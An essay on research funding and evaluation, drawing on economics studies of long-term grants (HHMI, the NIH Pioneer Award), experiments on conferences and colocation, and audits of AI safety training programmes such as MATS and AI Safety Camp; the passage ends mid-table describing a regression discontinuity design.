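Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, gives a general version with two periods, in which a success is worth the same whichever method produces it. The usual method succeeds with a known probability p. The new method initially has a lower expected probability q, but one success would raise that estimate to r, which is higher than p. Trying the new method first is worthwhile if

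q ≥ p − p(r − p) / (1 + r − p).

If p is 50% and r is 70%, the new method is worth trying when q is at least about 42%. The researcher accepts a lower chance of success in the first period because what she learns helps her choose a method in the second. Exploring is more worthwhile in a team, because once one member finds a better method, everyone can use it.

Manso then adds a funder who sees results but not which method the researcher chose. The researcher can also shirk, so unconditional pay isn't enough. The best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing extra for an early success, because that is more likely to come from the usual method. It rewards success in the second period and may also reward early failure. In some cases, someone who fails twice should earn more than someone who succeeds and then fails.

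In the model, the threat of dismissal discourages shirking but also pushes people towards safe work. Which effect matters more depends on how burdensome the researcher finds each method. A funder who wants exploration also has to commit in advance, because a series of short contracts never works as well as the best long one, and sometimes no such series can make exploration worthwhile for the researcher. The researcher also needs prompt feedback so that she can tell when to give up. The MATS Residency has a similar design, except that a review every 12 weeks can end a resident's support.

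This is a model of incentives, so it can't show how real scientists behave. Manso mentions some evidence that it applies to people, including a laboratory experiment he ran with Florian Ederer. In that experiment, pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation. The HHMI study was meant to test the idea on working scientists.

### How the economists made the comparison

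The study covered 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and followed their work until 2006. Because HHMI picks exceptional people, the economists compared these investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists from the same subfields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with average NIH grantees.

Even these prize winners were less successful than the HHMI investigators had been before their appointments, so the economists adjusted for the difference in two ways. The first was propensity-score weighting, in which they estimated each scientist's probability of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as gender, degree, career age, NIH funding and the number of high-impact papers from the scientist's own lab. They then gave more weight to prize winners who more closely resembled HHMI investigators. In one common version, a scientist with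 an estimated probability of 50% counts nine times as much as one with 10%.

The other was difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the HHMI group went from 1.0 highly cited papers a year to 2.0, and the prize winners from 0.6 to 1.1. The gap afterwards is 0.9, but the HHMI group's output rose by only 0.5 more than the prize winners', so the estimated effect of the appointment is 0.5 papers a year. This estimate is correct if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the appointment.

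José Luis Ricón examines the results in detail on his blog Nintil. By the economists' preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total publications by 39% and publications in the top 1% of citations by 96%. HHMI investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment.

For three years after appointment, the HHMI investigators and the weighted prize winners published about the same number of papers in the top 5% by citations. The prize winners may have been slightly ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant. The HHMI investigators pulled ahead only after four to five years. This fits Manso's model, in which people who explore should have slower and more variable results.

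Compared with the prize winners, HHMI investigators also worked on topics with newer keywords, and their keywords changed more after the appointment. Papers in a wider range of journals cited their work. According to MIT News, which covered the working paper in 2009, the investigators introduced about 10% more variety into their keywords than the prize winners did.

This evidence of novelty is weaker than the evidence on citations. Ricón points out that the effect on keyword age was not significant in the more robust of the economists' estimates. He puts the effect at about 0.027 years. That figure may instead be a proportion, which would make the keywords about 2.7% newer, but the effect is small either way.

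### How much of the difference did HHMI cause?

Ricón thinks a 96% increase may be too good to be true. The economists acknowledge that this estimate is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. Their simpler difference-in-differences estimate was 43%, which would still be a large effect for a change in how scientists get paid, but 96% is not an established figure.

Selection could account for part of even the smaller estimate. Before their appointments, HHMI investigators already had 2.28 times as many papers in the top 1% as the prize winners. HHMI interviewed candidates and could consider things that publication and grant records don't show. The economists' statistical model explained only 16% of the variation in who got appointed, and Ricón doubts that the rest was chance.

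He compares the problem to picking fund managers. Among the 100 funds with the best returns over five years, some have good managers and others were lucky. Their records look the same when you choose them, but the lucky funds later fall back towards the average. The prize winners' output of top papers did decline after the comparison began, while the HHMI investigators' output kept rising. HHMI may have been better at telling talent from luck, in which case the gap would have widened whatever contract it offered.

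The economists argued that if HHMI had merely picked better scientists, those scientists should not also have had more failures. But the HHMI investigators published 39% more papers in total, so by these figures the share of their papers that failed hardly changed. A larger or busier lab could produce more successful papers and more failed ones without taking more risks.

They also argued that HHMI had not simply attracted adventurous applicants, because universities nominated the candidates and had very few slots. Ricón replies that universities know what HHMI likes and will nominate adventurous scientists. The economists conceded that they could not rule out a version of this, in which the judges were good at recognising people who were about to do something new. They were somewhat reassured that the two groups had worked on similarly novel topics at the start.

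The working paper also compared HHMI investigators with 92 scientists who held NIH's MERIT award, and this comparison makes selection look more important. The award extends a grant by up to five years, usually three, and was open only to scientists who had already renewed an R01 and whose latest application scored near the very top. MIT News reports that HHMI investigators had twice as many top-5% papers as the prize winners and three times as many in the top 1%. Compared with the MERIT scientists, they had about the same number in the top 5% and 50% more in the top 1%.

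So most of the advantage disappeared when the comparison group was more distinguished. But the MERIT scientists also had longer support than ordinary grantees, which may have helped them catch up. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of choosing better scientists from the effect of supporting them for longer.

Differences in funding also complicate the comparison. Ricón puts an HHMI appointment at about $1 million a year, while an average R01 was between $340,000 and $570,000 a year. The difference in total funding was smaller, because HHMI investigators could also hold NIH grants. They had 1.35 times as much NIH funding as the prize winners before appointment but only 0.82 times as much by the end of their careers, so HHMI's money partly replaced NIH's. HHMI investigators may also have benefited from the institute's name. Their labs trained an average of 1.13 scientists who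 went on to win early-career prizes, compared with 0.24 for the prize winners' labs, and the economists thought adventurous young researchers might have sought out HHMI labs.

The study therefore measures the combined effect of time, freedom, money, feedback and prestige. Since the period it covers, HHMI has lengthened its terms from five years to seven and begun letting scientists apply directly. Ricón disputes the economists' statement that a typical R01 lasts three years, because fewer than 10% are that short. He attributes the error to their use of grants going back to 1960. An HHMI term is now only about two years longer than an R01, but HHMI renews more than 80% of its appointments, and a typical investigator keeps the support for 16 years.

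The economists did not know how easily, or at what cost, a funder could expand a programme like HHMI's, because less exceptional scientists might respond differently. Azoulay told MIT News that the study was "the first word on the topic, not the last", and that they had not concluded that NIH should become a version of HHMI.

### NIH tries something similar

In 2004 NIH introduced its Pioneer Award, which also funded people rather than projects. It paid about $700,000 a year for five years and could not be renewed. NIH later commissioned an evaluation of the first 35 recipients, which Ricón summarises. The evaluators compared these recipients with HHMI investigators, matched R01 grantees, randomly chosen R01 grantees and finalists who had narrowly missed the award. They counted citations and had 94 experts rate 1,923 papers for impact and innovation.

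Overall, the Pioneers did about as well as the HHMI investigators, although the experts rated the HHMI papers slightly higher. The finalists came next, followed by the matched grantees and then the randomly selected ones.

This casts some doubt on the view that very long horizons are what matter. Pioneer awardees had to compete for ordinary grants again after five years, which Azoulay and colleagues had predicted would discourage risk-taking. Either five years of freedom is long enough for most of the benefit, or both programmes succeeded mainly by choosing strong researchers. The finalists were somewhat weaker than the winners even before the award, so comparing the two groups doesn't settle which explanation is right.

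The Pioneer Award looks worse per dollar. An average R01 cost a little under half as much, and the same money spent on randomly chosen R01s would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more total citations. The Pioneers' best papers got more citations than the best papers from the random grants, so a donor who cares only about rare breakthroughs might still prefer the Pioneers, but Ricón found no figures for the best papers per dollar.

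The evaluators also asked what became of the ideas that NIH turned down. About 80% of the unsuccessful applicants pursued theirs at least in part, and 24% pursued them completely, using other grants or working without funding. This is rare direct evidence of what happens to ideas after a funder rejects them, and it suggests that a donor who funds such an idea shouldn't take all the credit if it succeeds. Of the 21 winners interviewed, seven had changed their plans and six thought their project had failed, which suggests that at least some of them took real risks.

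### Later research on longer grants

The HHMI study measured the combined effect of many grant features, so Myers and Tham tried to isolate the effects of length and size in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). They surveyed professors at 150 large American research universities and asked each how they would change their research if given a grant of a randomly chosen amount and duration.

Longer grants made professors more willing to pursue risky projects, but only if they had tenure, meaning a permanent job. This fits Manso's model, because an untenured professor on a seven-year grant may still lose her job after five years, so the grant doesn't protect her from failure. Both tenured and untenured professors said they would hurry less on longer grants. Professors offered larger grants leaned towards expanding their existing work, and those offered smaller ones leaned towards exploring.

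All these effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. The professors cared much more about money than time, and would give up only about $50,000 to make a grant last a year longer. Myers and Tham concluded that the terms of a grant affect who applies more than they affect what the winners do. The survey doesn't prove this, since professors may not behave as they say they would, and few had experience of the longest grants. Of the 222,041 real grants that Myers and Tham examined, very few ran for more than six years.

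Young scientists in Europe seem to have responded differently. According to *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), a 2022 study of the European Research Council by Reinhilde Veugelers and co-authors found that early-career grant winners became more likely to do risky research than unsuccessful applicants, but senior winners did not. This may be because a young scientist's first large grant brings independence, whereas Myers and Tham asked about different versions of a single grant. The study also found that the council's selection process penalised risky research, so the scientists most interested in taking risks may have been less likely to win grants.

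Tenure is the longest commitment most researchers get. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tracked 12,611 American academics from five years before tenure to five years after. On average, they published more each year until just before tenure. Afterwards, output stayed high in laboratory sciences such as biology but fell substantially in mathematics, economics and sociology.

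About two-thirds of the academics started at least one new topic after tenure, and nearly all continued at least one old topic. Their papers increasingly drew on unusual combinations of earlier work, but a smaller share were among the top 5% most cited. Papers on their new topics did better than their later papers on old ones, so part of the decline may have come from the old topics having less left to discover.

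This roughly fits the idea that job security encourages exploration, but the extra risk did not produce more highly cited papers, though it apparently did at HHMI. Five years may be too short for that, or the most influential new ideas may take longer to gain citations. Tripodi and colleagues also stress that they found a correlation. Novelty rose gradually, with no sharp jump in the year of tenure, so age or seniority could explain some of the rise.

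### What a small theoretical field can use

Theoretical AI safety research resembles mathematics more than laboratory biology. A tenured biologist has students, assistants and grants that keep a lab producing papers even if she slows down. A theorist on a long contract has much less of this support, and the fall in output among mathematicians suggests that some theorists would produce less. A donor would have to decide whether the more unusual work was worth the lower output.

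Independent theorists would probably value extra time more than the professors did. The professors' universities paid their salaries, so an extra year on a grant without extra money was worth little to them. An independent theorist has few costs besides her own living expenses, so for her a longer grant mostly means more months of salary. For the same reason, many of the Pioneer applicants could pursue a rejected idea from a secure job, but an independent theorist might have to abandon hers.

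HHMI also looked for scientists who had already made a major discovery without their former supervisors and could run a lab. Few theorists in AI safety have a comparable record, and several of the programmes that offer them time exist to help people without one. The HHMI study doesn't show that five years of freedom would help a talented newcomer. The Oxford scholars who couldn't tell whether their own papers were good would have had the same trouble with a longer contract.

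The lenient first review may be the hardest part to copy. HHMI could forgive an investigator's failures because biologists largely agree on what a well-designed experiment is, so they could recognise a sensible risk even when it failed. The experts who reviewed MIRI's work disagreed about how hard the results were and whether they mattered. If a theorist in this field has nothing to show after five years, her reviewers may be unable to tell whether she explored well, explored badly or did very little. In Manso's model, a funder can reward failure only because failure can be evidence of exploration, and it is poor evidence if reviewers can't distinguish exploration from shirking.

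One alternative is to fund many people briefly and stop supporting those who show no promise. Ricón describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and co-authors in which this approach produces the most breakthroughs. He objects that the model starts with a fixed set of projects, whereas researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing how long the funder will wait. A funder who drops people early may therefore never hear about ideas that take a long time to develop. This objection is especially strong for open-ended theory, where even the researcher may need years to find out whether a framing works.

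HHMI investigators took four to five years to outperform the NIH group, so an evaluation after two years would have shown no effect. Oxford's scholars had left by then. At Oxford's estimated cost of £81,000 per scholar per year, a funder would spend about £405,000 on each five-year appointment before it could expect to see a difference.

A funder that promises long appointments also has to be able to pay for them. HHMI spends almost $700 million a year from its own funds, whereas CEEALAR and PIBBSS have often had less than a year's money in hand. If their researchers expect the money to run out, they will make short-term plans even if their contracts are long. A donor could avoid this by paying for the whole appointment at the start.

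Azoulay and colleagues wanted NIH to test its reforms on randomly chosen review panels or applicants. They answered the objection that this gambles with scientists' careers by pointing out that every funding system already does. An AI safety funder could select researchers as usual, then draw lots to decide who gets one year of funding and who gets four. This would remove the selection problem that weakens the HHMI study, though with ten people in each group, one exceptional theorist could decide the result.

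## What experiments show about bringing researchers together

An organiser can run an experiment on a meeting without turning anyone away by randomly assigning who meets whom. Researchers at Harvard have done this, and others have studied chance events, such as a hurricane and an asbestos scare, that determined who met.

Meetings can start new collaborations, draw more attention to existing papers, and change what people work on. Studies often measure the first two because databases of papers and grants record them. But a theorist can gain a co-author and many readers without reframing her problem, so only a change in what people work on bears directly on whether meetings produce new framings.

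### Ninety minutes in the same room

In early 2012 Harvard offered up to $800,000 in small grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used these symposia to run a randomised trial, described in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They assigned 402 participants at random to twelve rooms, four each night. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards all participants received a booklet with everyone's poster and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information about each other as people who had shared a room.

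The researchers then counted joint grant applications. They found that 0.28% of pairs who had shared a room applied together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had attended on the same night but in different rooms, an increase of about 75%. Sharing a room for an hour and a half had about a third of the effect of working in the same hospital.

The percentages are based on very few people. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, while about 11 would have done so at the rate for pairs from different rooms.

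| Pairs in the same room | Expected joint applicants | Actual joint applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Same clinical area | 3 | 11 |
| Different clinical areas | 8 | 8 |
| All | 11 | 19 |

In each of the eight extra pairs, both researchers worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology. The symposium helped specialists find others in their own specialty but apparently produced no extra pairs across specialties. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that a short meeting will produce unusual combinations, though with numbers this small, a few chance encounters could have changed the result.

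The overall effect is uncertain too. Innovation Growth Lab slides on the trial give a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, and the simplest estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The setting was also favourable, since everyone worked in the same university system and had a grant to apply for.

An increase of 0.12 percentage points in each pair's chance of collaborating matters only when there are many pairs. The 120 people at Iliad's first conference formed 7,140 pairs, so an effect of this size would add about nine collaborations. The 30 participants at AFFINE formed 435 pairs, so the same effect would add about half of one. However, AFFINE's participants spent a month together, which is much more contact than 90 minutes at a poster session.

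### Smaller groups

More intense contact seems to have a larger effect. In *Catalyzing collaborations*, Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021) studied the Scialog conferences, where about 50 early-career scientists spend three days in discussions, some with only three or four people, and then form teams to write grant proposals.

The organisers used software to assign people to sessions, mixing disciplines and keeping acquaintances apart. The assignment wasn't random, but for one conference the software also produced many other schedules that scored almost as well, and Zajdela and colleagues used these for comparison. Among pairs who had not known each other before, roughly 15% of those who shared a small group wrote a proposal together, 8.7 times the 1.7% rate among those who would have shared a group under another schedule.

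This is far more than at Harvard, but participants had to find partners within three days, and the people they had just talked to were the obvious choice. The proposals show that strangers will team up, but not that their teams had better ideas. Pairs who had spent more time together were not significantly more likely to win funding.

### A hurricane, Gordon conferences and Dagstuhl

In August 2012, Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice. The programme was already complete, with about 3,000 people due to present papers. *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin, 2018) examines what happened to people who had planned to attend but never met there. For comparison, it uses the association's earlier meetings and those of a similar association in the Midwest, whose 2012 meeting went ahead.

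The cancellation made people 16% less likely to write a paper with another participant. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* reports 548 joint papers where the researchers had expected 624, a shortfall of 76, or about one for every 40 people who stayed at home. But participants did not produce fewer papers overall, even after adjusting for quality. They wrote with other people or alone instead, so an organiser who counts all the joint papers that follow a conference will overstate what it added to research.

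Gordon Research Conferences are smaller meetings in the natural sciences. *Functional informality* (Kotsou, 2023) describes how their organisers were trying, as early as the 1950s, to design social contact that would make scientists more productive. *Temporary Colocation and Collaborative Discovery* (Chai and Freeman, 2019) found that people who had never worked with another attendee became more likely to do so after a conference, and that existing collaborators became more likely to continue. The sample covered more than 1,200 attendees of 15 conferences, according to *Make the Most of Your Time (and Money)*, an account of the research from the business school publication ESSEC Knowledge. Attendance was not random. Chai and Freeman adjust for this statistically, but someone who registers for a conference on a new subject may have been about to look for collaborators in it anyway.

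Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that invites computer scientists to seminars, is the closest of these settings to theoretical AI safety. Some of its seminars are intended to launch new areas of research. *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (Staudt, Schumm and colleagues, 2013) uses a database of about 1.5 million publications to compare people who attended with people who were invited but didn't come. This deals with part of the selection problem, because the organisers had wanted both groups.

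Attendees and absentees published about equally often. Attendees already wrote more of their joint papers with one another before the seminar, and that share showed no lasting rise afterwards. Staudt and colleagues then looked at ten seminars whose guests did not come mainly from any one established conference, reasoning that these were meant to launch new areas. Those guests had collaborated less beforehand, but again there was no visible change. The seminars also did not seem to help early-career researchers more than others.

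This result is compatible with the positive ones. A seminar of 40 people contains 780 pairs, so an effect as large as Harvard's would add about one new collaboration. Staudt and colleagues tracked yearly group averages, in which one extra collaboration could easily go unnoticed. They also counted papers, so a seminar that changed how its guests thought about a subject would not have shown up in their figures unless the guests also wrote together.

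### More readers for existing papers

de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, also used the cancelled conference to study what a presentation does for a paper. They listed 29,142 papers scheduled for the two associations' meetings between 2009 and 2012. They tracked citations for all the papers from the association that cancelled in 2012 and for a random fifth of the Midwest association's papers.

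Four years later, 14.5% of the papers from the cancelled meeting had been cited at least once. The main estimate is that about 20% would have been if the meeting had taken place. The cancellation also reduced downloads by an average of four or five per paper. After four years it had no significant effect on a paper's chance of reaching five citations, so the clearest benefit of holding the meeting would have been a first citation or two for some papers.

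De Leon and McQuillin distinguish two ways a talk can help a paper. It can advertise the paper to the people in the room, or it can help the author improve and finish it. They found signs of advertising for well-known authors, who received extra citations from others in the same session. Less established authors seem to have benefited more from finishing their work. Papers from the cancelled meeting were also harder to find online two years later, which suggests that some authors had abandoned or delayed them.

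This benefit matters to a theorist whose half-formed idea might otherwise be set aside. The estimate may be too low, since the speakers had already prepared their talks when the storm arrived. But they all had a topic before the meeting, and MIRI's two workshop papers similarly came from ideas that participants brought with them.

Meeting can lead researchers to pay attention to each other's work for years. *The Effect of Temporary Colocation on Knowledge Flows* examines scientists who served together on NIH committees that review grant applications, using the timing of their service to separate the effect of meeting from other reasons for citing someone. Pairs who had served together cited each other more for up to ten years, and the effect grew with the number of times they had met. A funder who judges a meeting by citations may therefore consider it a success even if nobody there changed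 the direction of their research.

### Changes in what people work on

Two of these studies measured topics directly. One, *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020), is a follow-up of the Harvard trial. It tracked what participants published from 2013 to 2018 and used data from electronic badges that recorded when two people stood face to face. The badges worked for 306 participants, who formed 15,817 pairs.

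Lane and colleagues measured topics with the keywords that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to medical papers. They counted "sleep" as having passed from one scientist to another if the first had published on it before the symposium and the second did so only afterwards. People pick up common keywords anyway, so the relevant comparison is between pairs who had shared a room and pairs who had not.

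Sharing a room raised the proportion of transferred keywords by an average of 0.1 percentage points, from a typical level of 3.7%, but the margin of error was larger than the increase. It also had no clear average effect on joint papers or citations over the six years. The extra grant applications of 2012 did not lead to a measurable increase in joint research.

The effect varied, however, with how much the pairs already had in common. Pairs who shared between 3 and 11 keywords seem to have learned from each other. Among those who talked, an estimated 7.7% of later keywords had passed between them, compared with 4.1% among those who did not. The difference is about six keywords per scientist, roughly as many as a single paper has. Pairs with very little or a lot in common showed no clear gain. Lane and colleagues had predicted this pattern, reasoning that people need some shared knowledge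 to understand each other but learn little from someone who knows the same things.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Lane and colleagues tested two kinds of similarity against three outcomes, and some of those tests would look significant by chance. The estimate of 7.7% also assumes that sharing a room affected topics only through the conversations that the badges recorded, although a participant could have picked up an idea from a poster. Some related estimates can't be taken literally, such as the model's prediction that pairs from the same field who talked would make minus 2.2 citations of each other's work.

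Lane and colleagues also report that 21% of the journals linked to pairs from the same room specialised in imaging, compared with 6% for other pairs. But the totals were apparently 48 and 169 journals, so each percentage represents only about ten imaging journals. This is weak evidence that 90 minutes in the same room redirected anyone's research.

Keywords are also a crude way to look for a new framing. Librarians and software choose them from a fixed list, which can't contain a concept that nobody has named yet. If a scientist started asking a different question about sleep, her papers would still get the keyword "sleep". The measure can show a scientist moving into a subject that others already study. That is closer to Iliad's aim of bringing mathematicians into alignment than to finding new ways to state the problem.

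### Years in the same building

The other study of research topics concerns much longer contact. From 1997, the authorities removed asbestos from the Jussieu science campus in Paris and had to move its laboratories, in five waves over 17 years. Many labs moved at short notice and had little say in where they went. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) uses these moves to compare labs that became neighbours with labs that did not.

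Becoming neighbours made two labs 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Their joint papers were 1.36 times as likely to reach the top quarter by citations, though the neighbours also produced more weak papers. Catalini attributes this to working with someone down the corridor taking less effort, so that people start some projects that would not have been worth a trip across Paris and put more work into their good ones.

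The effect was largest for labs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other. Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that sharing a building made a big difference to labs that normally worked on different things. At Harvard, by contrast, the extra applicants all came from the same clinical areas. The two studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the contrast makes sense because two neurologists can see within minutes how they might work together, while a neurologist and a physicist may need months of informal conversation.

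If that is right, a residency or long seminar suits people from distant disciplines better than a conference does. PIBBSS similarly found that fellows whose disciplines were already close to AI safety made the fastest progress in a single summer. Scialog offers some hope for shorter meetings, because its organisers mixed disciplines and strangers still formed teams. But nobody has shown that such teams develop a shared way of thinking in three days.

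### Do meetings make a field think alike?

Catalini also found that neighbouring labs grew more similar in the topics they studied and the papers they cited. When labs moved apart, their research became less similar again. This is the best evidence here that contact changes what people work on.

Convergence can mean people are learning from each other. If a chemist adopts an idea from a physicist next door, their labs become more alike, but chemistry may gain a new approach. Convergence is more dangerous in a small field where most people attend the same few events. Shimi designed Refine because he thought newcomers were already absorbing the same assumptions, and a meeting could spread those assumptions faster than a mentor can.

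Suppose ten theorists each pursue a different framing, and each framing independently has a 5% chance of proving fruitful. The chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. Now suppose they spend a month together and keep only the four framings that most impress the group. Better criticism and more people working on each framing raise its chance to 8%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 28%. Each of the four would need a 12% chance to bring the total back to 40%.

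Whether the month did harm depends on how well the group can spot bad framings. If the six framings it dropped were hopeless, the month did no harm. But the experts who reviewed MIRI's research could not agree on which mathematics mattered, and ten newcomers are unlikely to do better.

Meetings may also help researchers find collaborators outside their existing circles. After the political science conference was cancelled, new collaborations formed more often within those circles. Campos and colleagues studied co-authorship rather than ideas, but people who work with outsiders at least have a chance to hear different assumptions.

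Who attends probably matters a great deal. A conference with 3,000 participants from more than 700 institutions mixes many groups. At Dagstuhl, invitees who accepted were already more closely connected than those who did not, so even when organisers choose invitees carefully, the people who come may already know each other's work. An AI safety organiser could check for this by comparing the people who accept with those who decline.

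In the Paris moves, labs that had shared a building did not collaborate significantly less after they separated, but their topics became less similar. Their joint work was also less likely to be among the most cited. Despite this drawback, a field that needs both collaboration and variety might do well to bring theorists together long enough to understand each other and then let them go home.

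## How AI safety programmes have been evaluated

The studies of conferences and long appointments compare people who had these opportunities with similar people who did not. AI safety programmes almost never publish such a comparison. In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to the field, examined the public claims of 17 programmes that train or support people entering AI safety, including MATS, PIBBSS and AI Safety Camp. She used AI to find the programmes' figures, then checked each one against the live web page.

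| What a programme might publish | Programmes that did, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 |

She estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes. All 17 score their applicants, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so each could follow up the people it narrowly rejected. Her audit covers only published material, and some organisers may know more than they have published.

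BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers. Staff estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they joined, then searched online to see how many were doing so later. They could have run the same search on the 108 applicants who received no offer, but did not. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how far the course caused any later move into AI safety work, because people apply for courses when they are already thinking of changing career.

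Satisfaction surveys are more common, and AFFINE and PIBBSS both relied on them. Pivotal reports a score of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly fellows would recommend its research fellowship, but adds that such scores are easy to game and "not the same as research impact".

### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a research lead for a few weeks. It has one of the smallest budgets of the 17 programmes in the audit and is the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Holton and Yagudin of Arb Research, a research consultancy, produced the assessment in 2024, and the organisers paid $10,000 for it.

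A survey of all 249 past participants in the camp got 24 replies. Four respondents said the camp had been pivotal in getting them into alignment research. They make up 17% of respondents, or 1.6% of all participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else.

Arb therefore also looked up 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or its sequels. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

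Eight out of 101 is 7.9%, and the assessment gives a range of 5–10%, with 70% confidence. With a sample this small, chance alone gives a 70% range of about 5–11%. The assessment's range therefore accounts for almost none of the uncertainty about whether those eight people would have entered the field anyway.

To estimate the cost per new researcher, Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and used the organisers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. The cost ranges from $6,000, if the camp runs on the lower budget and 10% of participants become researchers, to $60,000, if it runs on the higher budget and 5% do. The table also shows results for the lowest and highest rates in Arb's data, which the assessment did not use in its cost estimates.

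| Share who become researchers because of the camp | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, assuming no effect on anyone who didn't reply) | $37,000 | $187,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 20.8% (all 21 who began publishing) | $2,900 | $14,000 |

The highest figure is more than 60 times the lowest. The higher costs also rest on the pessimistic assumption that spending five times as much does not improve the camp.

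The assessment discloses a conflict of interest. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended the camp and had friends in its community. The assessment also presents Leech as a typical researcher produced by the camp. The directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the draft, but Sam Holton, who carried out the investigation, worked independently. He had expected to find almost nobody whose path had really changed, and the clear examples surprised him.

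Holton and Yagudin declined to judge the quality of anyone's research because they thought it too hard to tell how much a given paper helps with safety, or whether it does more to make AI systems capable. This is reasonable for a $10,000 study, but it means a participant who found a new way to frame a problem and one who wrote a routine paper each count as one researcher.

### What MATS alumni say

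The MATS fellowship is much larger. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for around 120 places in summer 2026. Fellows worked with a mentor for twelve weeks and received $15,000, housing, meals and $12,000 for computing. MATS tells applicants that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and published the response rate, which few other programmes do. Seventy-two people (46%) replied, and 78% of them were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

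Sixty-eight per cent of survey respondents had published alignment research during or since the programme, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. Seventy-eight per cent of respondents said the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That combined figure is hard to interpret, because someone who answers "possibly" may see only a 10% chance that the publication depended on MATS. Fewer respondents reported a definite change. Ten per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 8% said it had made the quality much higher.

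Fellows' answers about what they would have done without a programme are weak evidence, even when honest. A MATS fellow has to imagine how she would otherwise have spent the summer, and her answer may be biased because she likes the programme and knows that it needs funding. Most importantly, MATS selects people who were already trying hard to enter the field. Suppose 70% of the people it admits would have found a job in AI safety within two years anyway, and the programme raises this to 80%. MATS could then say that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety, although it made the difference for only one in eight of those who do.

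Thomas-Walters thought the most telling result was that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, because people that motivated would probably have entered the field some other way. That may be true, but people also give up three months' pay for something they can't get elsewhere, and alumni rated their mentors and fellow participants as the most valuable part of the programme. The figure is better evidence that the stipend is larger than some fellows need.

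### The promised update

Ryan Kidd of MATS said in the discussion of the audit that an updated impact analysis was coming. The closest available substitute is a May 2026 set of 31 analyses of applications and outcomes. The MATS analysis covers an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 with 123 respondents. According to the analysis, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so readers should treat the results as an upper bound.

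Some of the figures also contradict each other. The text says that 50–80% or more of respondents work for an AI safety organisation, but the table shows that about 95% do, and that about 81% work at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI). The text also says alumni credited connections and credentials more than skills, but "increased research/technical skill" is the most common answer in the table, with 32 mentions. Until MATS corrects these figures, the 2024 survey remains the better source.

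MATS also tracks alumni publications, a measure that doesn't depend on who answers a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* shows that 26 of 42 fellows from one 2024 cohort had published at least once, compared with 12 of 87 from the ninth cohort. The earlier group had had about two years to publish and the later one about six months, so the difference does not mean the programme got worse. A fair comparison would compare each fellow with a rejected applicant from the same round, and the same tracker could follow both.

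### Six hundred profiles

Christopher Clay has assembled the largest collection of data on alumni careers, with 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including MATS and PIBBSS. Thomas-Walters dates Clay's work to January 2024, but it is probably from around the beginning of 2026, because a reader compared its 218 MATS profiles with the 446 alumni MATS was then reporting, and the same number appears in MATS's call for summer 2026.

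Clay estimated that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, which matches MATS's figure. He warned that he had produced the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as AI safety. He also thought the LinkedIn profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. People who left the field may be less likely to list an AI safety fellowship on their profiles, which would make the estimate too high.

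In Clay's data, 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship, so different programmes can count the same careers as well as the same organisations. Clay called the effect of a fellowship on whether people enter the field "the Golden Egg" and asked for help in measuring it. His data alone are not enough to measure this effect because they include no rejected applicants.

### How a regression discontinuity works

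Thomas-Walters proposes to fill this gap with a regression discontinuity, which uses the admission cutoff in place of an experiment. For example, a programme might score applicants out of 100 and admit everyone with at least 70. Eighteen months later, an evaluator would look up who works full-time in AI safety.

| Score | Admitted? | Working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 60–65 | No | 40% |
| 65–70 | No | 46% |
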